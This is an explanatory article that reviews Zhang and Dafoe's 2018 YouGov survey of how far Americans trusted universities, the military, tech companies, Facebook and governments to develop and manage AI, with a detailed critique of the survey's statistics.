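# American public trust in actors to develop and manage AI: Zhang and Dafoe's surveys for the Centre for the Governance of AI

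## How the 2018 survey measured trust

In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults about artificial intelligence (AI). Among other things, they asked how much confidence people had in various institutions, companies and groups to build or oversee AI in the public's interest. These "actors", as Zhang and Dafoe called them, ranged from university researchers and the US military to Facebook and the United Nations. Research on public opinion about AI was still new, and Zhang and Dafoe described their findings as "more suggestive than conclusive" in their 2019 report *Artificial Intelligence*, where the results first appeared.

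Zhang was then a doctoral candidate at Yale and a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a group at the University of Oxford that studied the politics of advanced AI. Dafoe directed the centre and was an associate professor at Oxford. They designed the questionnaire, and Zhang analysed the answers. The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and Good Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded the survey. The polling company YouGov did the fieldwork.

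Zhang and Dafoe published the trust results twice. Their January 2019 report covers the whole questionnaire, including automation at work, rivalry with China and machines that could outperform most people at most jobs. A year later, they published *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a seven-page paper for a conference on AI and ethics in New York. It uses the same data but concentrates on trust and on 13 policy problems that AI might raise, and it adds a review of research on earlier technologies and one new statistical analysis. Because they did no new interviews, the paper does not independently confirm the report's findings.

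Zhang and Dafoe asked about trust partly because they expected voters to influence AI policy in time, as voters had influenced policy on immigration and trade. They also had two precedents in mind, genetically modified (GM) food and nanotechnology, where laypeople depend on experts to tell them what the risks are. In the studies they reviewed, people who trusted scientists and regulators accepted GM food more readily, and people who distrusted the food industry tended to oppose it. Americans with little confidence in nanotechnology business leaders thought the technology riskier. One of the studies also suggested that people prefer government regulation when they trust the government more than they trust major companies. These findings are all correlational. Someone who already dislikes GM food may come to distrust the firms that sell it, and it is hard to tell from a survey at a single point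 in time whether the dislike or the distrust came first.

### From 2,387 interviews to 2,000 respondents

YouGov interviewed 2,387 members of its online survey panel between 6 and 14 June 2018. To represent the population, it drew a target sample from the 2016 American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. It then matched the interviewees to this target on gender, age, race and education, and kept 2,000 of them.

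Matching leaves some imbalance, so YouGov weighted the responses to make the answers of under-represented groups count for more. It pooled the 2,000 respondents with the census-based records and used logistic regression to estimate, from age, gender, race, education and region, how likely each person was to belong to the census-based records. It sorted people into ten bands by that estimate and weighted the respondents band by band. Finally, it adjusted the weights to match the 2016 presidential vote and the share of the population in each combination of gender, age, race and education.

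Weighting changes the trust results little. Zhang and Dafoe print weighted and unweighted percentages side by side. The share expressing trust is the weighted percentage of respondents who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of confidence, and the unweighted figure differs from it by less than 1.5 percentage points for every actor on both questions. This suggests that imbalances in the traits used for weighting had little effect on the results, but it doesn't rule out bias from other traits. Everyone in the sample had joined an internet panel, and people who are at ease online may well see Google or Amazon differently from people of the same age and schooling who are not.

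Zhang and Dafoe also pre-registered their analysis by filing a plan on a public site, the Open Science Framework, before they analysed the data. Such a plan stops researchers from trying one calculation after another until something looks statistically significant. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe say the plan covered "nearly all" of the work. The exception is a new analysis, which they label exploratory, that tested whether trust predicts support for developing AI. The survey measured that support with a separate question on whether anyone should be developing AI at all. Pre-registration does not improve the quality of the sample or the questions. The data and code are on the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*.

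### The wording

Before giving any opinion on whether to develop AI, respondents read a definition of it as computer systems that "perform tasks or make decisions that usually require human intelligence" and can do so without explicit human instructions. They also saw five current uses of AI, picked at random from a list of 14 that included translation, spam filters, skin cancer diagnosis, plagiarism detection and film recommendations. The list included no weapons, and the closest example to surveillance was identifying people from their photos. Respondents who later rated the military or the CIA had therefore just read about mostly civilian and mostly helpful software, and a different list might have produced different ratings.

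Zhang and Dafoe measured trust to develop AI by asking, "How much confidence, if any, do you have in each of the following to ..." They measured trust to manage AI with a question that opened the same way but asked about confidence "to manage the development and use of AI", also in the best interests of the public. Respondents could answer "I don't know" or choose one of four levels of confidence, which were scored from 0 to 3: no confidence (0), not too much (1), a fair amount (2) and a great deal (3). An actor's mean trust score is its average on this scale.

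The phrase about the public's best interests limits what we can learn from the answers. A person might think the National Security Agency (NSA) highly capable of building AI but doubt that the public would benefit, or think a university well-meaning but slow. In either case, they would have to combine two judgments in one answer. Zhang and Dafoe acknowledge the problem and suggest that later surveys ask separately about competence, transparency and honesty.

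The two questions had different lists of actors, because Zhang and Dafoe thought some actors unsuitable for one question or the other.

| Type of actor | Trust to develop AI | Trust to manage AI |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Military; civilian government; NSA; FBI; CIA | Federal government; state governments |
| International | NATO; a research organisation such as CERN | International organisations such as the UN and EU; the UN; a research organisation such as CERN |
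| Corporate | Tech companies; Google; Facebook; Apple; Microsoft; Amazon | Tech companies; Google; Facebook; Apple; Microsoft; Amazon |
| Other | University researchers; a non-profit such as OpenAI | A scientific organisation such as AAAI; the Partnership on AI |

Only the six corporate actors and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, appear in both columns. The survey included CERN because some policy researchers had proposed an international AI laboratory modeled on it. For the other actors, the survey doesn't allow a direct comparison between trust to build AI and trust to manage it. Respondents never rated the military or university researchers as managers of AI, for instance.

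For little-known actors, the survey offered a short explanation that appeared when a respondent moved the mouse over the name. Some of these explanations were rather flattering. The one for OpenAI described a non-profit with backing from tech investors "that seeks to develop safe AI", and the one for AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, mentioned its promotion of "responsible use of AI". The Partnership on AI was described in the item itself, as an association of tech companies, academics and civil society groups. Even so, between 18 and 23 percent of respondents answered "don't know" about the actors with explanations and about the Partnership on AI, compared with 11 to 15 percent for all the others. Respondents were also judging OpenAI as a non-profit, before it announced in March 2019 a new structure that would let it take investors' money for a capped profit.

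### Five actors each, from lists of 15 and 13

For each question, the software showed each respondent five randomly chosen actors in a grid, rather than the full list. This kept the task short (the median respondent finished the whole survey in 13 minutes). Because the selection was random, the people who rated Facebook should resemble the people who rated the FBI. Amazon may look better next to Facebook than next to Microsoft, but such effects should largely cancel over hundreds of respondents.

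In both publications, Zhang and Dafoe write that respondents rated five actors out of 15 for each question, and in a footnote to the 2019 report they refer to "two sets of 15 actors". This is a slip, since their appendix lists 15 actors for the "develop" question but only 13 for "manage".

The sample sizes show that the "manage" list had 13 actors, not 15. Two thousand people rating five actors each produce 10,000 ratings, which is an average of about 667 per actor for a list of 15 and about 769 for a list of 13. The "develop" actors received between 597 ratings (Microsoft) and 730 (the CIA), which fits a list of 15. The "manage" actors each received between 713 and 827, so their average cannot be 667. Their 13 sample sizes also add up to exactly 10,000, which leaves no ratings for two more actors. The mistake does not harm the results, and the shorter list gave each "manage" actor a slightly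 larger sample.

### Margins of error

Splitting up the task had a price in precision. The margin of error is the range around an estimate that reflects the luck of the draw in sampling, and Zhang and Dafoe use the conventional 95% confidence level. For a percentage near 50 in a simple random sample of 666 people, which is how many rated university researchers, it comes to

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{666}} \approx 0.038,$$

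or 3.8 percentage points either way. Had all 2,000 respondents rated university researchers, it would have been 2.2 points. With the 769 ratings of a typical "manage" actor it is 3.5. These figures ignore the weights, and unequal weights generally widen the margin somewhat.

The difference between two actors' ratings is less certain than either rating alone. If separate groups of about 667 people rated each actor, the margin of error on the difference would be around 5.4 points. The groups were mostly separate, since only about 190 of the 2,000 respondents would be expected to have rated any given pair on the "develop" question. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that Americans as a whole trust one actor more than another. Zhang and Dafoe report margins of 0.06 to 0.08 for the mean trust scores, on a scale from 0 to 3.

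None of this covers errors that have nothing to do with chance, such as an unrepresentative panel or a leading description of OpenAI.

### What happened to the "don't know" answers

More than one answer in ten was "don't know" for every actor. The share expressing trust is calculated from all answers, including these, so a "don't know" lowers it as much as a "no confidence" does. The effect is largest for little-known actors. About 40 percent of respondents expressed trust in a non-profit such as OpenAI to develop AI, but among those who gave an opinion the figure was about 52 percent.

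For the mean trust score Zhang and Dafoe did something else. They replaced each "don't know", and the handful of skipped answers, with the weighted overall mean. The military shows how this works. Among respondents with an opinion, the published percentages give an average of

$$\frac{3(17.16) + 2(32.19) + 1(23.92) + 0(14.40)}{17.16 + 32.19 + 23.92 + 14.40} \approx 1.59,$$

yet the published score is 1.56. Filling the gaps with the military's own average would have left the score at 1.59, so the replacement value must have come from a wider pool. Pooling the answers about all 15 "develop" actors gives an overall mean of about 1.31. Some 12.3 percent of respondents had no opinion on the military, and counting them at 1.31 gives

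$$0.877 \times 1.59 + 0.123 \times 1.31 \approx 1.56.$$

The same calculation reproduces the published scores of all 15 actors to within about a hundredth of a point.

Recoding therefore moves every score towards 1.31, lowering the scores of trusted actors and raising those of distrusted ones. Facebook averages about 0.79 among people with an opinion and 0.85 in the published figures. The gap between the military and Facebook shrinks by about an eighth, from 0.81 to 0.71. The order of the actors barely changes, but the published scores make Americans look slightly less divided about these institutions than the people with an opinion were.

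The method also makes the scores look more precise than they are. It gives everyone without an opinion the same value, as if that value were known, which reduces the spread of the data while keeping the sample at full size. For university researchers, an unweighted calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.08 among people who expressed an opinion and 0.07 after recoding, which matches the margin Zhang and Dafoe published.

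## Which actors Americans trusted to develop and manage AI

About half of the respondents trusted university researchers (50 percent) and the US military (49 percent) to develop AI in the public's interest. Tech companies were the most trusted to manage AI, but with only 42 percent. Facebook was the least trusted on both questions. The table, based on the appendices to Zhang and Dafoe's 2019 report, gives the share of respondents expressing trust in each actor, the percentage of "don't know" answers and the mean trust score. A dash means the actor was not listed for that question.

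| Actor | Develop: trust (%) | Develop: don't know (%) | Develop: mean score | Manage: trust (%) | Manage: don't know (%) | Manage: mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 50 | 15 | 1.56 | – | – | – |
| US military | 49 | 12 | 1.56 | – | – | – |
| Tech companies | 44 | 12 | 1.44 | 42 | 13 | 1.33 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 11 | 1.40 | 38 | 15 | 1.24 |
| Research organisation such as CERN | 41 | 19 | 1.42 | 37 | 18 | 1.27 |
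| Amazon | 40 | 12 | 1.33 | 35 | 15 | 1.24 |
| Non-profit such as OpenAI | 40 | 23 | 1.44 | – | – | – |
| Google | 39 | 13 | 1.34 | 33 | 14 | 1.20 |
| NSA | 38 | 13 | 1.28 | – | – | – |
| Apple | 37 | 14 | 1.29 | 33 | 14 | 1.20 |
| FBI | 35 | 12 | 1.21 | – | – | – |
| CIA | 35 | 13 | 1.21 | – | – | – |
| NATO | 30 | 21 | 1.17 | – | – | – |
| US civilian government | 30 | 14 | 1.16 | – | – | – |
| Facebook | 19 | 13 | 0.85 | 21 | 13 | 0.91 |
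| Partnership on AI | – | – | – | 39 | 19 | 1.35 |
| Scientific organisation such as AAAI | – | – | – | 38 | 21 | 1.35 |
| United Nations | – | – | – | 29 | 13 | 1.06 |
| International organisations such as the UN and EU | – | – | – | 28 | 15 | 1.10 |
| US federal government | – | – | – | 27 | 13 | 1.05 |
| US state governments | – | – | – | 27 | 12 | 1.05 |

### Universities and the military

University researchers and the military were the groups Americans trusted most to develop AI, as Zhang and Dafoe report, but neither ranked meaningfully above the other. They were 0.8 percentage points apart, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points on the difference, and their mean trust scores were identical. Opinion about the military was perhaps a little more divided. Seventeen percent of respondents had "a great deal" of confidence in it, the highest figure for any actor on either question, and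 14 percent had none. For university researchers, the figures were 14 and 13 percent.

University researchers and the military also had only a modest lead over the other actors. University researchers were 5.7 points ahead of tech companies, just outside the margin of error, and the military was 4.9 points ahead, just inside it. The mean trust scores are slightly stronger evidence of a lead, with both actors 0.12 ahead of tech companies and a margin of error of about 0.10.

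The survey did not ask respondents to rate universities or the military as managers of AI, so it does not show whether Americans would want either to govern the technology. The report's executive summary makes this easy to miss because it ranks all the actors together. Universities and the military come first, followed by a broad middle group that includes the Partnership on AI, tech companies and the intelligence agencies, then governments and the UN, and finally Facebook. Zhang and Dafoe explain in a footnote that they combined the questions about developing and managing AI because the results were similar. But someone may trust the army to build a system and still want another body to decide how the army uses it.

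### Majority trust

Zhang and Dafoe also write that university researchers were the only actor that a majority of Americans trusted to develop AI. Of the 666 people who rated them, 334 expressed trust, one more than half. That is 50.15 percent with or without weighting, and the margin of error is 3.8 points, so the true figure could easily be 47 or 53 percent.

The claim also depends on how one treats the "don't know" answers. An actor can fall short of a majority because people distrust it or because they have no opinion of it. The next table separates the two for the most trusted actors, and its last column excludes people with no opinion.

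| Actor | Trust (%) | Little or no confidence (%) | Trust among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To develop AI* | | | |
| University researchers | 50 | 35 | 59 |
| US military | 49 | 38 | 56 |
| Non-profit such as OpenAI | 40 | 37 | 52 |
| Research organisation such as CERN | 41 | 40 | 51 |
| Tech companies | 44 | 43 | 51 |
| *To manage AI* | | | |
| Scientific organisation such as AAAI | 38 | 40 | 48 |
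| Tech companies | 42 | 45 | 48 |
| Partnership on AI | 39 | 42 | 48 |

Among people with an opinion, trust in both university researchers and the military exceeds 50 percent by more than the margin of error, which is about four points. Three more actors are just above 50 percent, within that margin. University researchers therefore stand apart from the other actors only if "don't know" counts as an absence of trust. One argument for counting it that way is that an actor a fifth of the public cannot judge doesn't have the public's confidence in any useful sense. But a person who has never heard of CERN has not rejected it. Leaving such people out assumes that they would divide like everyone else if they learned more, which the survey can't test.

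The non-profit gains the most from the recalculation, moving from seventh place to third, level with tech companies. Nearly a quarter of respondents had no opinion of it, and the rest were rating a non-profit, not the OpenAI of later years.

On the "manage" question, no actor reaches 50% trust on either calculation. Even for the three best-rated actors, people with little or no confidence outnumbered those who trusted them. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe describe Americans' trust in these institutions as "low to moderate", which fits the "manage" results better than the "develop" results.

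### Developing AI and managing it

Of the seven actors on both lists, six were trusted less to manage AI than to develop it. The drops ranged from 2.6 points for tech companies to about 6 for Google and Microsoft, and averaged 4.4. Facebook gained 2.5 points, which is within the margin of error. Only the drops for Google and Microsoft exceed their margins of error, but the agreement across all six actors suggests that people were slightly warier of them managing AI than developing it. Distrust of companies supervising a technology they profit from can't be the whole explanation, because CERN, a research organisation, also lost 3.6 points.

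Respondents generally gave lower ratings for managing AI than for developing it, which is another reason to distrust the combined ranking. For example, the intelligence agencies are in the same tier as the Partnership on AI, but respondents rated the agencies only on developing AI and the Partnership only on managing it.

Zhang and Dafoe's best-known claim about managing AI is that Americans trusted tech companies and non-governmental organisations more than governments. The text of both publications gives 41 percent for tech companies and 26 percent for the federal government, but the appendix gives 41.83 and 27.12 percent, which round to 42 and 27. Dropping the decimals before adding the two positive answers would produce the figures in the text, though Zhang and Dafoe do not explain the discrepancy. It hardly affects the comparison, because the gap is about 15 points either way, with a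 margin of error under 5. Zhang and Dafoe also cite OpenAI as an example of a non-governmental organisation when making this claim, but the survey asked about OpenAI only as a developer of AI. The non-governmental organisations that people rated as managers were the Partnership on AI and scientific organisations such as AAAI.

Facebook is an exception to the claim, since it scored 6 points below the federal government. Intergovernmental research organisations such as CERN also complicate the claim, since they scored 37 percent, close to AAAI and well above the UN. On the "develop" question, American government bodies ranged from 49 percent for the military to 30 percent for the civilian government. Respondents seem to have distinguished political bodies from technical or professional ones at least as much as public bodies from private ones.

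Respondents rated each actor separately, and the survey did not ask which should be in charge, so a 15-point lead does not amount to support for self-regulation. Zhang and Dafoe note that when Darrell West of the Brookings Institution asked Americans in 2018 who should decide how AI systems are designed and deployed, half said they did not know or declined to answer.

### "Tech companies" and the companies themselves

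Tech companies in general scored higher than each of the five companies the survey named. Microsoft trailed by only half a point on developing AI and by less than the margin of error on managing it, but the other four trailed by more. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon averaged 40 percent on developing AI, compared with 44 percent for tech companies in general, and 35 percent on managing it, compared with 42 percent. Including Facebook would lower both averages much further.

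Zhang and Dafoe report this pattern without explaining it, but the full distribution of answers suggests a reason. Between 10 and 12 percent of respondents had "a great deal" of confidence in each of the four companies to develop AI, about the same as the 10 percent for tech companies in general. On managing AI, Amazon's 10 percent was the highest such figure for any actor. But more respondents had no confidence in the named companies to develop AI. The figure was 18 percent for Microsoft and 22 percent for Google, Apple and Amazon, compared with 15 percent for tech companies. People seem to find it easier to object to a named company, because they can think of a product they dislike or a story about privacy, while "tech companies" leaves them free to think of whichever firms they prefer.

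Company size may also play a part, since all five named companies were very large. In June 2018, 67 percent of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in small business, compared with 25 percent for big business, according to the trend table in Gallup (2026). Respondents who pictured start-ups when they read "tech companies" would probably have expressed more trust.

General hostility to the named companies is a less likely explanation. Brookings' *How Americans’ confidence in technology firms has dropped* describes a YouGov poll from June and July 2018, almost the same weeks as Zhang and Dafoe's survey, in which 5,400 people rated their confidence in a range of American institutions. Amazon had the second-highest rating and Google the fourth. Good Authority explains that the poll named some institutions and described others in general terms, such as "major companies". If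 naming a company were enough to lower its rating, Amazon would be unlikely to rank so high. The doubts Zhang and Dafoe recorded probably have more to do with AI, or with whether the companies would serve the public's interest, than with their shopping and search services.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook was by far the least trusted actor to develop AI. Its 19 percent was 11 points below the next-lowest actor, the civilian government, and 41 percent of respondents had no confidence in Facebook at all. On managing AI, Facebook was 5 to 6 points behind the state and federal governments. That gap is larger than the margin of error but only about half as wide as the one on developing AI, so Zhang and Dafoe overstate it when they say Facebook had a "much lower rating than any other actor".

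The survey's timing may help explain how respondents rated Facebook. In the spring of 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had misused the data of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress about it on 10 and 11 April. Cambridge Analytica announced its closure on 2 May, and YouGov began interviewing five weeks later.

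But trust in Facebook was already low before the scandal. Zhang and Dafoe ran a pilot survey on 13 and 14 July 2017 through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and found substantially less confidence in Facebook than in other actors to develop and regulate AI. In a later talk, *How social science research can inform AI governance*, Zhang described trust in the company before the scandal as "similarly low". The pilot is good evidence that Facebook already lagged behind the others, but since neither publication gives its figures and Mechanical Turk workers are not a cross-section of the country, it is only weak evidence of how much further the scandal lowered trust.

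A poll of 18- to 29-year-olds by Harvard's Institute of Politics supports the first point. Before the Cambridge Analytica news broke, only 26 percent of them trusted Facebook all or most of the time (Harvard Gazette, 2018). They trusted Amazon and Google much more, and Twitter and Uber about as little as Facebook. Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about Twitter or Uber, so Facebook may look more unusual in their results than it would have on a longer list of companies.

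In a January 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, Zhang suggested that news coverage of manipulation on Facebook around the 2016 election could have caused the low trust in the company. She agreed that the amount of personal information people give Facebook might also have contributed. The survey did not ask respondents for their reasons.

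### General confidence in institutions

The ratings may reflect Americans' general opinion of these institutions, with AI making little difference. In the same interview, Zhang said that university researchers and the military also rank highest in surveys about trust on other issues.

The closest comparison is a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, which also asked about confidence to act in the public's best interests. Three-quarters or more of Americans had confidence in the military and in scientists, and fewer than half in business leaders and elected officials, according to Pew's *Most Americans trust the military and scientists*. The order is much the same in Zhang and Dafoe's results, but trust in the military and university researchers to develop AI was at least about 25 points lower, and at least 16 points lower even among people with an opinion. Both surveys asked about the military,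 but university researchers are not quite the same group as scientists.

Governments show no such drop. In the Pew survey, 73 percent had little or no confidence in elected officials, so at most 27 percent had more. The federal government's rating for managing AI was also 27 percent. The most trusted institutions seem to have been trusted less on AI than they usually are, while the least trusted had little trust to lose. Some of that usual trust was already weak. Pew Research Center's *Mixed Messages about Public Trust in Science* (2017) described most people's confidence in scientists as "soft", and no more than a third had a great deal of confidence in any of the groups.

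Gallup's figures for June 2018 show a similar contrast, although its answer options differ. Some 74 percent had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the military, far above its rating for AI. Higher education had 48 percent, about the same as university researchers had for AI. (By June 2026 the two had fallen to 61 and 38 percent.)

General confidence explains trust in companies less well. Amazon ranked near the top of the 2018 poll that Brookings describes, but only 40 percent trusted it to develop AI, 9 points fewer than trusted the military. If people had been repeating their overall opinion of each institution, the two would have been closer together.

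Zhang thinks respondents relied on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, when they rated the military. In the 2019 interview, she said the rating surprised her because many people who work on AI policy worry about autonomous weapons. She suggested that the public might not know about the military applications it would find troubling. She proposed testing this with an experiment that tells some respondents what an actor is building and compares their trust with that of the other respondents. The 49 percent figure might be lower if the question mentioned weapons, which the survey's examples of AI left out.

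## Party, income, education and support for AI

Neither the 2019 report nor the 2020 paper gives trust ratings by party, income or education. An interviewer from the Future of Life Institute asked Zhang whether Republicans and Democrats differed in their trust in universities and the military. She replied that the existing data could answer this, but that she "would need to check and get back to you". The published interview includes no later answer. *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang's 2021 handbook chapter reviewing research on the subject, does not break the ratings down either. Respondents stated their party, income and education, so anyone could calculate the missing figures from the public data.

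Zhang and Dafoe did publish subgroup results for support for developing AI, and readers can easily mistake these for results about trust.

### Who supported developing AI

Overall, 41 percent of respondents supported developing AI, 22 percent opposed it and 28 percent did neither. The table shows the largest differences that Zhang and Dafoe highlight. The third column gives each gap in standard deviations, from a regression that controls for the other characteristics in the survey, such as age, race, religion and employment. One standard deviation is about 1.1 points on the scale from -2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

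| Groups compared | Support (%) | Gap after controls | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates and people with high school or less | 57 and 29 | 0.18 | ±0.12 |
| Household incomes above $100,000 and below $30,000 | 59 and 33 | 0.16 | ±0.16 |
| People with and without programming or computer science experience | 58 and 31 | 0.30 | ±0.12 |
| Men and women | 47 and 35 | 0.17 | ±0.10 |

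The adjusted gaps are modest. The gap for college graduates, 0.18 standard deviations, is about a fifth of the step from "neither support nor oppose" to "somewhat support". The income gap is barely statistically significant.

In 2018, Democrats were 0.20 standard deviations more supportive of AI than Republicans after controls, with a margin of error of 0.12. Independents were about level with Republicans. The pattern was different when the survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. The only party difference Zhang and Dafoe list as significant for that question is that Republicans were more supportive than independents.

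Zhang and Dafoe suggest that women, people with less education and people on low incomes were less enthusiastic about AI because automation threatens their jobs more. They cite a poll in which 19 percent of people earning under $50,000 thought they were likely to lose their job to automation, compared with 8 percent of those earning over $100,000. But Zhang reports in her handbook chapter that workers in jobs more open to automation do not think themselves at higher risk, and that the correlation between workers' forecasts and some economists' forecasts is as low as 0.11. If automation explains the gaps in enthusiasm, it probably isn't because people judge the risk to their own jobs accurately.

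### Why support cannot stand in for trust

The question about support for AI named no company or government, so it did not measure trust in particular developers. A person may support building AI but distrust everyone who is building it, or trust universities completely but oppose AI because it could take their job.

Zhang writes in her chapter that questions about support "could be measuring the general level of trust in AI", and on that basis she describes women and people of lower socioeconomic status as less trusting. But this is trust in a technology rather than in the organisations developing it, so it doesn't show that people on low incomes had less confidence in Microsoft or the FBI than people on high incomes did. Zhang also criticises such questions for asking about AI without saying who uses it or where.

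There is good evidence that Americans' support for AI depends partly on who uses it. In a 2019 Pew survey that Zhang cites, 59 percent of Americans found it acceptable for the police to use facial recognition to assess security threats in public spaces, but only 15 percent accepted advertisers using it to track responses to their ads. The purposes also differ, so trust in the users may explain only part of the gap. Democrats were less willing than Republicans to accept police use, and Zhang suggests they may trust the police less in general.

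Republicans could also have trusted some actors more than Democrats did and others less. Zhang cites another survey in which 85 percent of Republicans thought that social media platforms censored their views, against 62 percent of Democrats. (The chapter prints "Republicans" for both figures, apparently by mistake.) Republicans might therefore have rated Facebook lower than Democrats did while rating the military higher. A single measure of support for AI can't show such a pattern, and neither can the national ratings. About half the public trusted the military to develop AI and about half trusted university researchers, but the two groups could have been mostly the same people, drawn from both parties, or mostly Republicans for the military and mostly Democrats for the researchers.

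### What the trust data could detect

A breakdown of trust would be much less precise than the breakdown of support. All 2,000 respondents answered the support question, but only about a third of them rated any given actor on developing AI. The sample included 470 Republicans and 699 Democrats, so about 157 Republicans and 233 Democrats rated each actor. For percentages near 50, the margin of error on the difference between the parties is

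$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{157} + \frac{0.25}{233}} \approx 0.10,$$

or 10 percentage points. A true gap of exactly that size would reach statistical significance only about half the time, because chance would push the observed gap below the threshold as often as above it. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a gap, the true difference must be about 1.4 times the margin of error. The next table applies both standards to the groups of most interest.

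| Groups compared | Ratings per actor, "develop" | Margin of error, "develop" | Gap found 80% of the time, "develop" | Margin of error, "manage" | Gap found 80% of the time, "manage" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 157 and 233 | 10 points | 14 points | 9 points | 13 points |
| Incomes below $30,000 and above $100,000 | 177 and 100 | 12 points | 18 points | 11 points | 16 points |
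| High school or less and college graduates | 247 and 204 | 9 points | 13 points | 9 points | 12 points |

Income is the hardest to study, partly because 303 respondents preferred not to state theirs. All the characteristics are slightly easier to study with the "manage" question because its list of actors was shorter.

These figures again don't account for weighting. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report (2026) gives a design effect of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults, which means that weighting widened its margins of error by about 30 percent. An effect that large would widen the 10-point margin of error for party to 13 points. Weighting probably widened the margins less in the 2018 survey, whose published margins of error for trust are close to unweighted ones.

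Testing for party gaps actor by actor would take 28 comparisons, 15 on developing AI and 13 on managing it. Even if the parties did not differ at all, one or two would be expected to look significant at the usual 5 percent level. A surprising gap for one actor would therefore be weak evidence unless similar actors showed it too.

The data are better suited to broader questions, such as whether Republicans trusted the whole list of actors more than Democrats did, because that comparison could use all five ratings from each respondent. The margin of error would be about 6 points if each person gave the same answer five times, since the extra ratings would add no information, and in practice it would be smaller.

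The party categories also need checking, because the "Independent/Other" group is surprisingly large, with 831 respondents, or 42 percent. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, the Republican and Democratic groups include people who merely lean towards a party, and most Americans who call themselves independents say they lean one way when pollsters press them. The leaners may still be among the independents. Moving them to the parties would give larger party groups and smaller margins of error, though leaners may differ from committed partisans.

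### Does trust predict support?

In an analysis added in the 2020 paper, Zhang and Dafoe report that trust in the various actors does not predict whether a person supports developing AI. They contrast this with GM food and nanotechnology, and conclude that distrust of institutions "does not necessarily predict opposition to AI development". If that is right, a company or government that gained the public's trust could not expect support for AI to rise as a result.

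The result comes from two regressions, one for each trust question, that predict support on the scale from -2 to 2. Zhang and Dafoe use the survey's four types of actor, with "others" (such as universities and non-profits) as the reference group. Each rating is a row of data, so every respondent contributes five rows.

| Coefficient (standard error) | Trust to develop AI | Trust to manage AI |
|---|---|---|
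| Corporate actors | -0.02 (0.03) | -0.03 (0.02) |
| International actors | -0.01 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| US government actors | -0.01 (0.03) | 0.02 (0.03) |
| Intercept | 0.26 (0.03) | 0.26 (0.03) |

None of the coefficients for types of actor is close to statistical significance. But it is unclear what they measure, because the published tables have no coefficient for trust itself. If the model included respondents' confidence ratings, the tables would normally have a row showing how much support rises with each extra point of confidence.

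The coefficients may instead only mark which type of actor a row is about. In that case the model would be

$$\text{support}_i = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\beta_k T_{ijk} + \sum_{m=1}^{19}\gamma_m x_{im} + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{m=1}^{19}\delta_{km} T_{ijk}x_{im} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $T_{ijk}$ is 1 if the $j$th actor shown to person $i$ is of type $k$ and 0 otherwise, and the $x$ terms are the demographic controls. The equation does not include respondents' confidence in the actor.

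The random choice of actors would then push the coefficients towards zero, however strongly trust and support are linked. Suppose half the public trusts every actor and scores 1 on support for AI, while the other half trusts none and scores -0.5. Trust predicts support perfectly in this example, but the software shows companies to both halves equally often. Average support is therefore 0.25 in both the rows about companies and the rows about universities, so the model estimates no difference between them.

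The degrees of freedom fit this reading. Zhang and Dafoe report 79 for each model, which is the number of coefficients apart from the intercept. Three types of actor, 19 demographic controls and the 57 combinations of the two add up to 79. A confidence rating and its 19 combinations with the same controls would raise the total to 99. Three separate trust scores, one for each type of actor in the table, would also give 79, but the model would then leave out trust in universities and non-profits, and it would make little sense to call them the reference group.

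Another regression in the same paper has the same structure. It predicts how important people consider AI policy problems such as data privacy and cyber attacks, and its 259 degrees of freedom match 19 controls, 12 markers for the problem shown and 228 combinations of the two. Markers make sense there because the outcome is a rating of the problem shown, which can differ between a person's rows, whereas support for AI is the same in all five. Zhang and Dafoe may have reused the structure without allowing for that difference.

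Other details in the tables are consistent with this reading but don't prove it. The intercept of 0.26 is close to the average support of 0.25 among all respondents with an opinion. If the model had markers for three types of actor and controls centred on their averages, the intercept would be the average in the rows about universities and non-profits. The random draw of five actors should also produce standard errors of roughly 0.025 to 0.034, close to those in the tables. But a model that included trust could produce a similar intercept and standard errors if the estimated effect of trust was close to zero.

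If the coefficients measure the effect of trust, they are strong evidence against a link between trust and support. On developing AI, for example, the estimate for companies would imply that support differs by at most about a quarter of a point between people with a great deal of confidence in them and people with none. If the coefficients only identify the type of actor, the tables contain no evidence about whether trust and support are linked.

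The code for the regressions would answer this question, but the public code may not include them, because it is for the 2019 report and the regressions appeared a year later. The simplest check would be to regress support on the confidence ratings using the public data. Until someone does that, it is safer to treat the relationship between confidence and support as unknown than as absent.

### The comparison with food and nanotechnology

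The contrast with earlier technologies is therefore unproven, though research on those technologies shows a fairly consistent link between people's trust in institutions and their attitudes to the technology. In the studies Zhang and Dafoe review, consumers who trusted the food industry less were more reluctant to buy food made or packaged with nanotechnology. People who doubted that government agencies would protect them from nanotechnology's hazards also thought the risks were greater.

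People can trust a profession but have little confidence in its work on a particular product, so a general measure of trust may not be enough. Americans generally trust scientists, but only 19 percent thought scientists understood the health effects of GM food very well, and the public believed that scientists cared more about their industry than about the public. Nanotechnology was less familiar, and a review that combined 11 surveys from developed countries found that people generally expected more benefit than risk from it, though many were unsure.

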